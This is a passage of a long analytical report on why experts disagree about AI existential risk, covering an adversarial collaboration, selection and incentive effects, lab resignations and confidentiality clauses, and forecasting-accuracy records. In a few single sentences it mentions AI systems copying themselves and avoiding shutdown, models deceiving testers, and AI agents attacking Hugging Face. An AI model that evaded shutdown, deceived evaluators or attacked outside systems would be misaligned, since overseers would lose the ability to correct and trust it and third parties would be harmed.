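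### Eight weeks of argument

If sceptics and worriers disagreed mainly because they hadn't understood each other, a long and careful exchange should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such an exchange, held in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were all specialists, referred by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

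The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

Even the five-point fall may have had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

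Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But their median estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, and trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

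Most sceptics were open to changing their views, but they wanted demonstrations. One of the questions that mattered most to both sides was whether, by 2030, an organisation such as METR would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. If evaluators found no such abilities, the worried side would become somewhat less worried.

A consistent forecaster's current estimate of catastrophe $C$ must equal the average of what she would believe after each possible answer to such a question. If $E$ is the event in question, then

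$$P(C) = P(E)\,P(C \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(C \mid \text{not } E).$$

To illustrate how informative the better questions were, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a worried participant who starts at 25% and thinks a reassuring event is 20% likely. Her estimate drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. A single observation could therefore greatly change the estimate of someone whom eight weeks of argument had barely moved.

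Gates noticed that machine learning researchers similarly preferred technical material by other researchers to philosophical material. But the collaboration is weak evidence about these researchers, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute had also chosen participants who disagreed strongly, and the worried ones must have known most of the arguments for years. An AI researcher who has never considered the subject could well change their views much more.

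### Whether the better informed are right to worry

If researchers who know more about AI risk are more worried about it, their knowledge isn't necessarily the cause. Grace and colleagues grant that thinking more about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, so the worry could be justified. But they add that people may think about AI risk a lot because it already worries them.

A related problem is that a researcher who finds one essay about AI risk silly has little reason to read another. Those who find it convincing carry on, and after five years nearly all the well-read people are worried, even if most of those who tried the subject rejected it. Researchers' timelines could also explain both the reading and the worry. A researcher who expects human-level AI within ten years has a good reason to read about its effects and, as Gates found, is more likely to take the risk seriously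 than someone who thinks it will never come.

Even where reading does cause the worry, the reading may be one-sided. If three good arguments each double the odds of catastrophe and three equally good ones each halve them, a researcher who starts at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) and reads all six should end up back at 5%. If she reads only the three alarming ones, her odds rise to 8 to 19, or about 30%. She knows more than she did and has learned nothing false, but her estimate is about six times too high. Reading only the reassuring arguments would mislead her just as badly in the other direction.

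Safety researchers can reply that most of their colleagues have heard a one-sided story too, from companies selling AI products. And if the arguments for concern are stronger than the replies, a balanced reading list would also make people more worried. But it might not worry everyone. The sceptics in the collaboration understood the case for concern after 80 hours of work and still kept their estimates near 0.1%, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain all scepticism.

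### A study that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results when researchers don't choose what they read. A study could recruit machine learning researchers from universities and frontier labs without telling them it was about risk, then ask when they expect HLMI and how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction. It would randomly assign them to read the strongest case that the risk is high, the strongest case that it is low, both, or something unrelated. Proponents of each view should choose the material that argues for it. The researchers would answer the same questions again one week and six months later.

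If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers and $r$ is the correlation between people's answers before and after, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points is roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 (1-r^2).$$

Answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 points in 2023. To detect a five-point difference, the study would need about 330 people per group if it didn't use their earlier answers. If it adjusted for those answers, and they had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, it would need about 120 per group, or 480 across the four groups. That is easily achievable, since ESPAI has had several times as many respondents.

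If reading both cases raised people's estimates and the rise lasted, prior worry couldn't explain it, because the reading was assigned at random. If each one-sided packet moved people towards the view it argued for while the balanced packet didn't change their views, much of the link between reading and worry could come from one-sided material. To test whether worry leads to reading, the organisers could let the group given unrelated material choose something to read at the end, and see whether those who were more worried at the start chose articles about risk.

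The organisers could also use the same participants to test whether experience with AI systems changes researchers' views. They would give a random half of the academics several weeks of generous access to the strongest available models for their own research, then compare changes in their timelines and extinction estimates with those of the other half. This part would exclude lab staff, who already have such access.

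Participants can change their minds without becoming more accurate, so they should also forecast things that will be known within a year, such as how often new models deceive their testers or how well they do on unfamiliar research tasks. If the people who had read the case for high risk became better at predicting deception, that would be some evidence that they had learned something about AI from the arguments, although it wouldn't show that their estimate of the risk of extinction was right.

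## Whether selection and incentives explain the differences

People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers and to take a job studying them. Someone who thinks AGI is close similarly has a reason to join a frontier lab. These selection effects, in which people's views influence which groups they join, stay in or leave, could make the groups disagree even if nobody's work had changed their mind. Incentives could exaggerate or hide the disagreement by affecting what people say.

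Selection could easily account for the whole gap in views between safety researchers and the rest of the field, though nobody has shown that it does. Incentives are a popular explanation but explain less than people think, because a determined critic can find an incentive behind almost any statement.

### Who enters

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 machine learning researchers are highly worried about AI, and that the worried are 20 times as likely as the others to go into safety work (20% of them do, compared with 1%). Then 200 worried researchers and 90 others become safety researchers. In general, if a fraction $w$ of the field is worried and the worried are $k$ times as likely to enter, their share among safety researchers is

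$$\frac{kw}{kw + (1-w)} = \frac{20 \times 0.1}{20 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 69\%.$$

Selection could produce a large gap in views even if no one learned anything after choosing a job. If 10% of a field were highly worried about AI risk and those researchers were much more likely to choose safety work, 69% of safety researchers could be highly worried, compared with 8% of everyone else. The same thing may have happened among trained forecasters. If those who came to think extinction likely left to work on AI safety, the remaining forecasters would seem less worried than the whole group had been.

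A much weaker effect could explain the real gap. In Bensinger's poll, ten of 15 technical safety researchers put the risk above 10%, while 47% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents put it at 10% or more. Selection alone would produce that difference if worried people were only about 2.3 times as likely as others to enter safety work. The two questions are too different for this to be a serious estimate, but career choices probably depend on beliefs at least that much, since few people would spend their working lives on a danger they thought was imaginary.

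The way a sample is chosen can add to the effect. McLean acknowledges that all the safety researchers he approached at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk. He also couldn't get an interview with anyone from MIRI, so his sample probably left out the most alarmed people as well as the unconvinced. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suspects that ESPAI has a milder version of the same problem.

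The same arithmetic applies to people who expect AGI soon. If 20% of researchers expected it within ten years, and they were six times as likely as others to join a frontier lab, 60% of the labs' recruits would hold that view before starting work. Sceptics can also choose a different subfield. Suppose half of new PhD students think that larger language models will lead to AGI, and 80% of these believers choose to work on language models, but only 40% of the sceptics do. Two-thirds of the new language model researchers would then be believers, compared with a quarter of the students who chose other subfields, such as robotics or planning. A survey taken before any of them began research would find a gap of about 42 points between the two groups.

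Some of the worried researchers presumably entered safety work because they had studied the arguments and found them convincing, so selection doesn't mean that their reasons were bad. But they did that thinking before they joined, so the figure for the whole field already includes it. Treating the 10% and the 69% as separate pieces of evidence therefore counts the same 200 people twice.

### Who stays and who leaves

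Studying AI risk can change safety researchers' minds, but departures can hide the change. Suppose that 200 safety researchers, 69% of the total, are worried, and that 50 of them decide after five years of study that the risk is small. If all 50 stay in the field, the worried share falls to 52%. If they move to other jobs, it falls only to about 63%, so a survey of safety researchers would show less than half of the change.

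It is hard to guess whether worried researchers at frontier labs are more likely to stay or to leave. Part of Coxon's complaint, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, is that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Others, like Nanda, stay because they believe their work lowers the risk. So the people who remain aren't necessarily unworried. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is one employee's impression, but if he's right, senior staff may be more worried because they know more about what the company is building, or because they joined earlier,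 when Anthropic was small and attracted mainly people who were already worried.

Resignations give a distorted picture of the views of researchers who stay. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, 300 are highly worried about AI risk. If 30% of the worried and 10% of the others leave in a year, 56% of the 160 who leave are worried, while the worried share of the remaining staff falls from 30% to 25%. The public would hear mainly from the worried leavers, since people who leave for a better salary rarely write publicly about why. A series of alarming resignations can therefore occur at a lab where most researchers are not highly worried and the worried share is falling.

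Many of the resignations aren't about extinction. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) cites the weak restrictions in a Google contract and the failure of powerful people to keep their promises about AI ethics. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who left Google in 2026, objected to its military work. Before 2026, most of the public criticism from departing researchers was about OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI may have given its staff more to object to. People who feared a catastrophe may also have been more content at Anthropic, which presents itself as the lab most concerned about safety.

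Noncompete clauses may make the labs' workforces more alike in their opinions by limiting who can move between them. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes clauses that keep departing staff from joining rivals for months, and in some senior cases for a year on full pay. A former employee called a year "forever in AI". Such a clause wouldn't stop someone like Coxon, who left the industry altogether, but it might stop a worried DeepMind researcher from moving to Anthropic.

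### What each group stands to gain

Critics of every group accuse it of believing what suits it. The trouble is that the same incentive usually suits more than one belief.

| Group | Incentive | A statement it would explain | A contrary statement it would also explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Shares in the company | AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, so the company is worth a lot | AI is safe, so customers and investors can relax |
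| Lab staff | Fear of regulation | The danger is small, so new laws are unnecessary | The danger is great, so governments should adopt the rules we drafted |
| Lab staff | Loyalty | The danger is small, because our colleagues are careful | The danger is great, because our rivals are reckless |
| Academics | Competition for grants | AGI is close, so universities need money to study it | AGI is far off, so funders should pay for new ideas |
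| Academics | Expertise in methods that language models have displaced | Language models will soon reach their limits | Language models are dangerously powerful, so people should use more predictable methods |
| Safety researchers | Funding that depends on the risk | The risk is high, so the work is urgent | The risk is manageable, so the work is worth paying for |

According to Fortune (2026), when AI companies stress the dangers of their technology, sceptics see an attempt to make the products "seem all-powerful". Loyalty can also shape views through fear of competitors. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

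Companies that fear regulation don't always deny the danger. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin accuses Anthropic of privately circulating a draft federal bill that would make it very hard to stop a dangerous training run. The Commerce Secretary would have to prove an imminent risk to a court in Washington, any order would lapse after 45 days, and states could no longer require companies to publish safety plans. Wiblin campaigns for more pressure on the labs, so this is an opponent's reading of the bill. If it's accurate, a company can warn of catastrophe in public while trying to limit the government's power to prevent one. He also thinks the labs fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave, which would give managers a reason to sound worried about AI whether or not they are.

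Critics point out that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend on the risk being high. Defenders reply that anyone who wanted money or fame would have chosen another career. Both claims can be true, because someone who didn't enter safety work for the money may still, ten years later, have a financial reason not to conclude that the work was pointless.

A financial stake can be a reason to trust someone's forecast as well as to distrust it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts investment in AI as useful evidence because it reflects informed bets by people "with skin in the game", but warns that people with stakes in AI companies may try to distort prediction markets to influence what others believe about timelines. People with money at risk have a reason to judge the future accurately and a reason to mislead others about it, so their investments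 are better evidence of their beliefs than their later statements.

A claim about incentives is useful only if it predicts in advance who will say what, and where. Otherwise it can be made to fit anything people say. For example, if lab staff talk about danger to raise the value of their shares, they should sound more alarmed in public than in anonymous surveys, and less alarmed after giving up their shares. If they play down the danger to avoid regulation, they should sound less alarmed in public than in surveys, and become more outspoken after leaving.

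### Whether people say what they think

Some researchers do understate their estimates to others. One respondent to the 2020 poll by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. They answered the poll honestly, but they had noticed themselves giving unusually low probabilities for transformative AI in two conversations with people whom a high number might put off. If many people do this, public estimates should be lower than anonymous ones.

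The available numbers don't clearly show that people at AI companies understate the risk in public. Hubinger's public figure is above 10%, and International Business Times Australia reports that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10–25%. The median answers from ESPAI's anonymous respondents were 5% and then 10%. But these are different people answering different questions, and researchers with high estimates are probably more willing to announce them. Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private can't be checked from outside, although the chief executive of his former company has spoken publicly about the risk.

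To measure how much publicity changes what researchers say, and in which direction, survey organisers could tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that their names will appear beside their answers, then compare the two halves. For the comparison to be fair, they would have to record who drops out on hearing this, since people with the most embarrassing opinions might be the most likely to leave.

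Contracts and dismissals are a more definite obstacle to candour. Kirsch published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed with Google in 2024 and said that it "forbids any criticism forever". International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that other DeepMind staff in Britain then found the same clause in their contracts. British law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, such as one about a danger to health and safety, but one employee thought the only purpose of an unenforceable clause could be to "intimidate people". At the end of October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the ban against people who leave. Google has dropped the post-employment ban for new hires but hasn't changed existing contracts.

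A ban on criticising Google discourages statements such as "our tests missed this" or "managers ignored that warning". An employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* said that disclosures by staff are often the only way the public learns about such harms. The ban wouldn't stop anyone from saying that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and Nanda gave his own estimate while working at Google DeepMind. So the public may hear plenty of lab employees' general fears but very little of the evidence behind them.

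A dispute at OpenAI could have a similar effect. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The three dispute this and warn that the firings are having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. The firings could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is correct, because researchers who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

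Some employees speak out despite the risk of dismissal. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. Famous researchers can find another job within days, so they risk less by speaking out than junior engineers do. The insiders the public hears from may therefore be unusually senior as well as unusually worried.

### Statements that cost something

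Coxon's resignation is the best available test of the theory that lab staff exaggerate the danger to raise the value of their shares. He left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers who had resigned over safety, mostly from Google, had worked at their companies for years, and their stock had presumably vested.

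The test isn't perfect, because Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which should also benefit if frightening talk makes AI companies look valuable. But he also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which is unlikely to attract investors. He may also have wanted attention rather than money. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and some people would give up a lot of money for that. Forfeiting the shares is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that he is right, and we can infer little from it about the colleagues who kept theirs.

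Comparing people's views before and after they leave would be better still, but there is very little evidence of this kind. Sutskever became more sceptical of scaling after he left OpenAI, when he also had less money to scale with. The four former lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more divided than current lab staff about the path to automated AI research. Leaving may have freed them to express their doubts, or they may have left because of those doubts. Nobody asked them the same question while they still worked there.

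### When a motive should count

A person's motive for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A safety researcher whose salary depends on AI being dangerous may still be right that it's dangerous, and people can check any argument she gives. For example, Aschenbrenner's motives hardly matter when he extrapolates trends in computing power, because anyone can repeat the calculation.

A motive matters when people have to take someone's word for something, as with Amodei's claims about how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's research. How much it matters depends on what the person would have said if the truth were different:

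$$\text{new odds of danger} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{she warns} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{she warns} \mid \text{no danger})}.$$

Suppose a researcher with nothing at stake would warn the public 80% of the time if AI were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should raise a listener's estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous from 10% to about 31%. Another researcher, who benefits from alarm, would warn the public 95% of the time if AI were dangerous and 80% of the time if it weren't. His warning should raise the estimate only to about 12%, but a listener who concluded from his motive that AI must be safe would be mistaken. If he instead said that AI is safe, against his own interest, the estimate should fall to about 3%, the same as if the first researcher had said so.

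How much weight to give lab staff's warnings depends on which way their motives bias them, which is unsettled. Their warnings should be taken very seriously if they want to reassure regulators, because warnings would undercut that aim, but largely ignored if they want to impress investors. Coxon's warning deserves more weight than most because he gave up one of the things that might have biased it.

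Motives also have more influence on estimates that have little evidence behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who calls a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". If so, a researcher has no calculation to check her estimate against, and it could drift from 5% to 15% because the higher number suits her job, her friends or her reputation, perhaps without her noticing.

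Colleagues' views are likely to shift in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated. More than a thousand signatures from frontier-lab employees are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be, even if every signatory is sincere.

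## Which groups have forecast AI progress more accurately

If every group has motives that could distort its judgement, one way to compare them is to score their forecasts. AI experts did better than superforecasters on the few AI questions with a proper comparison, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts' views. Nobody appears to have scored frontier-lab staff as a group, so their claim to predict AI progress better than other people is still untested.

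### What a score can show

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$, and one who gives it 30% scores $(1-0.3)^2 = 0.49$. If the event doesn't happen, the two scores swap.

A handful of questions shows very little about who forecasts better. If four unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives each one 70% is exactly right, but she will outscore someone who gives each one 30% only about 65% of the time. Otherwise they tie or she loses. Few forecasts about AI have come due, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

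Scoring also gives people a reason to say what they think. If someone believes an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$, she should expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. With a true belief of 70%, she expects 0.21 if she reports it honestly and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. A researcher paid by this rule loses money by sounding more alarmed, or calmer, than she is. ESPAI's payments don't depend on accuracy.

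### The 2022 tournament

The best comparison of AI experts with superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part from June to October 2022, competing on questions about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved others' forecasts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

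In an existential risk forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the results AI systems went on to achieve.

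| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups finished forecasting a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and both were badly surprised. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no event, the experts' four probabilities would have an average Brier score of 0.58, and the superforecasters' would have 0.82. The gap between the scores is more informative than their level, because forecasters had to spread their probability over many possible benchmark results, and whichever one occurred would have been given a low probability.

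The table favours the experts, but how strongly depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But language models improved faster than expected in general, which probably explains all four results. If so, the four rows together provide only about as much evidence as one typical row, or about 3 to 1.

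Over all 38 questions, the experts had no advantage. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Such an algorithm does well on unlikely events and things that change slowly, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing the most accurate group would have.

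The climate questions suggest one reason why the experts' lead on AI disappeared. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. This pattern fits the idea that specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, and that this optimism happened to make their forecasts more accurate on AI.

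### A standing panel of experts

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), should eventually provide a much longer record. It began in June 2025 and will survey its members monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public, whose pay depends partly on their accuracy. The breakdown below covers 280 of the experts, grouped by the field in which the organisers first found them.

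| Field | People in the sampling frame | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The industry group is closer to the frontier labs than the "industry" group in most surveys, because the organisers looked for people who had contributed to frontier models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money. But these people were by far the least likely to join. Murphy and colleagues correct for some differences between those who joined and the group they were meant to represent, and report that their main conclusions don't change. This correction can't remove the bias that arises if lab employees who agree to monthly surveys think differently from otherwise similar colleagues who don't.

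The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts in the first three rounds, and the small differences between them were rarely statistically significant. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts, so most of the disagreement must be within professions. If private information gave people in industry very different expectations for the near future, their forecasts should have stood out. But the industry group had only 57 people, not all of them work at frontier labs, and some questions were about topics like electricity use and AI companionship, where seeing an unreleased model wouldn't help much.

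Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy as questions come due. No comparison by profession seems to have appeared so far.

### How the panel's forecasts are doing

In late 2025 the panel predicted how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

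A reader pointed out under that post that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one at best, but together they had solved three different ones. The median forecast of 14% equals about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. They still underestimated the result, but a single result on 15 problems is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

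Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks experts ahead of superforecasters and the public overall. The median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath mathematics test by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, a figure the companies had passed by July. Todd is a member of the panel, and his review is informal and covers only selected questions, so it's weaker evidence than a scoring of every question that has come due. The review also includes a success for forecasters who expected slower progress, since most people correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

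Superforecasters no longer forecast the slowest progress on every question. In the April and May 2026 round, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the best AI model completes four times out of five. For the end of 2026, superforecasters expected 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median year than experts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2047 compared with 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

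Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. The superforecasters' 2022 record is therefore a weaker reason to discount their current views, because it partly reflects opinions they have given up.

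Even describing a group's view can be hard, as a dispute about another question shows. The institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* rejects the description of superforecasters' answers as "bullish". In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

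### Groups without a record

ESPAI covers more AI researchers and more milestones than any other survey, yet nobody appears to have published scores for its milestone forecasts by employer, subfield or type of work. One obstacle is the small number of answers per task. In 2023 each respondent gave dates for only four of 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task. If 2% of respondents worked at frontier labs, each task would have about five estimates from them. AI Impacts looked up the employers of 369 respondents, enough for only about 38 estimates per task from companies and universities combined.

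The milestones are also hard to score. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to, so a milestone may have been reached even if no one has publicly demonstrated it. Scoring only the milestones that AI has clearly reached would favor forecasters who gave early dates.

Todd reports that in the 2024 round, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof. The LEAP experts had answered an easier version of the question, which also counted substantial help from AI. Their median was a 60% chance by 2040, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%. If the proof is validated, the median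 answer would have a Brier score of 0.16, the most confident quarter would score below 0.04 and the most doubtful quarter above 0.49. Experts on a single panel would then differ far more in accuracy on this question than AI experts and superforecasters did over the 2022 tournament.

Researchers may also have forecast some advances too early. Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and later rounds. If the later respondents were right, those in 2016 expected most of these tasks too early.

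No published study seems to have scored frontier-lab staff as a group against academics or forecasters on the same questions either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) could begin such a comparison, because it collected forecasts from employees of AI companies separately from those of economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. But those forecasts are about the economy, and lab staff claim to have better information mainly about what the next models will be able to do.

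### Skill or a fast period

A group that always expects fast progress would look skilled in a fast period. Imagine one group that gives a 70% chance to every question about whether AI will beat its recent trend, and another that always gives 30%. If AI beats the trend on eight questions out of ten, the first group's average Brier score is

$$0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.2 \times 0.49 = 0.17,$$

and the second group's is 0.41. If AI beats the trend on only two of the ten, the scores are reversed. Neither group knows anything about any particular question, but after a few good years the optimists would seem to deserve a lot more trust.

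The best test is to compare optimists and pessimists on questions where progress could turn out slower or faster than expected. A 2025 survey by the AI Digest came close to doing this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the survey's 421 forecasters, whom the AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and social media. Most were junior people with some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. At the start of the year, they predicted the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two, 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test, where AI reached 82%, and seven points too high on a coding test, where AI reached 81%.

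People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than people who expected it later, even in a year of rapid progress. They scored −0.014 on average and the others scored 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Chance could easily produce that difference ($p = 0.39$). However, 90% of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison was mostly between short timelines and very short ones. It can't show how they would have done against someone who expected HLMI in 2100.

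### From benchmarks to HLMI and extinction

A good record of forecasting benchmarks is a reason to trust a group's benchmark forecasts for the next year or two. It supports the group's timelines only as far as those timelines depend on benchmarks. Someone may expect AI to pass every test by 2028 but not expect HLMI for decades, because she thinks the tests leave out most of what makes a job difficult. She and a colleague who expects HLMI in 2030 would make the same short-term predictions, so scoring those predictions would not show which of them is right about HLMI.

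Even within a single year, accuracy in forecasting benchmark results didn't reliably carry over to other questions about AI. The same 421 forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

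Longer-term questions also raise the problem of who decides the outcome. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. LEAP's AGI question depends on whether most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so a member could answer it well by understanding her colleagues, even if she understands AI less well. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises this objection to an earlier LEAP question on the speed of progress. It recommends instead asking members directly how likely such progress is, and adding separate questions that can be scored.

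Benchmark forecasts are even less relevant to extinction risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that a superforecaster reached 0.38% by combining a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 with a 0.76% chance of extinction if it does. If the experts' better record on AI convinced her that powerful AI was certain to arrive by then, her estimate would rise to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what such systems would do and whether people could control them, which none of the benchmark questions tested.

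The tournament's results fit this reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. With 169 participants, a correlation would need to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a weaker one could have gone undetected, especially since most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. But the more accurate forecasters showed no sign of leaning towards either the superforecasters' or the experts' estimates of extinction risk.

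Waiting won't do much to show which group is more accurate either. The median superforecaster put the probability that humanity will reach 2100 without going extinct because of AI at 99.62%, and the median AI expert put it at 97%. If humanity does, the outcome would favour the superforecasters by about 1.03 to 1.

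## How different weights change the combined estimate

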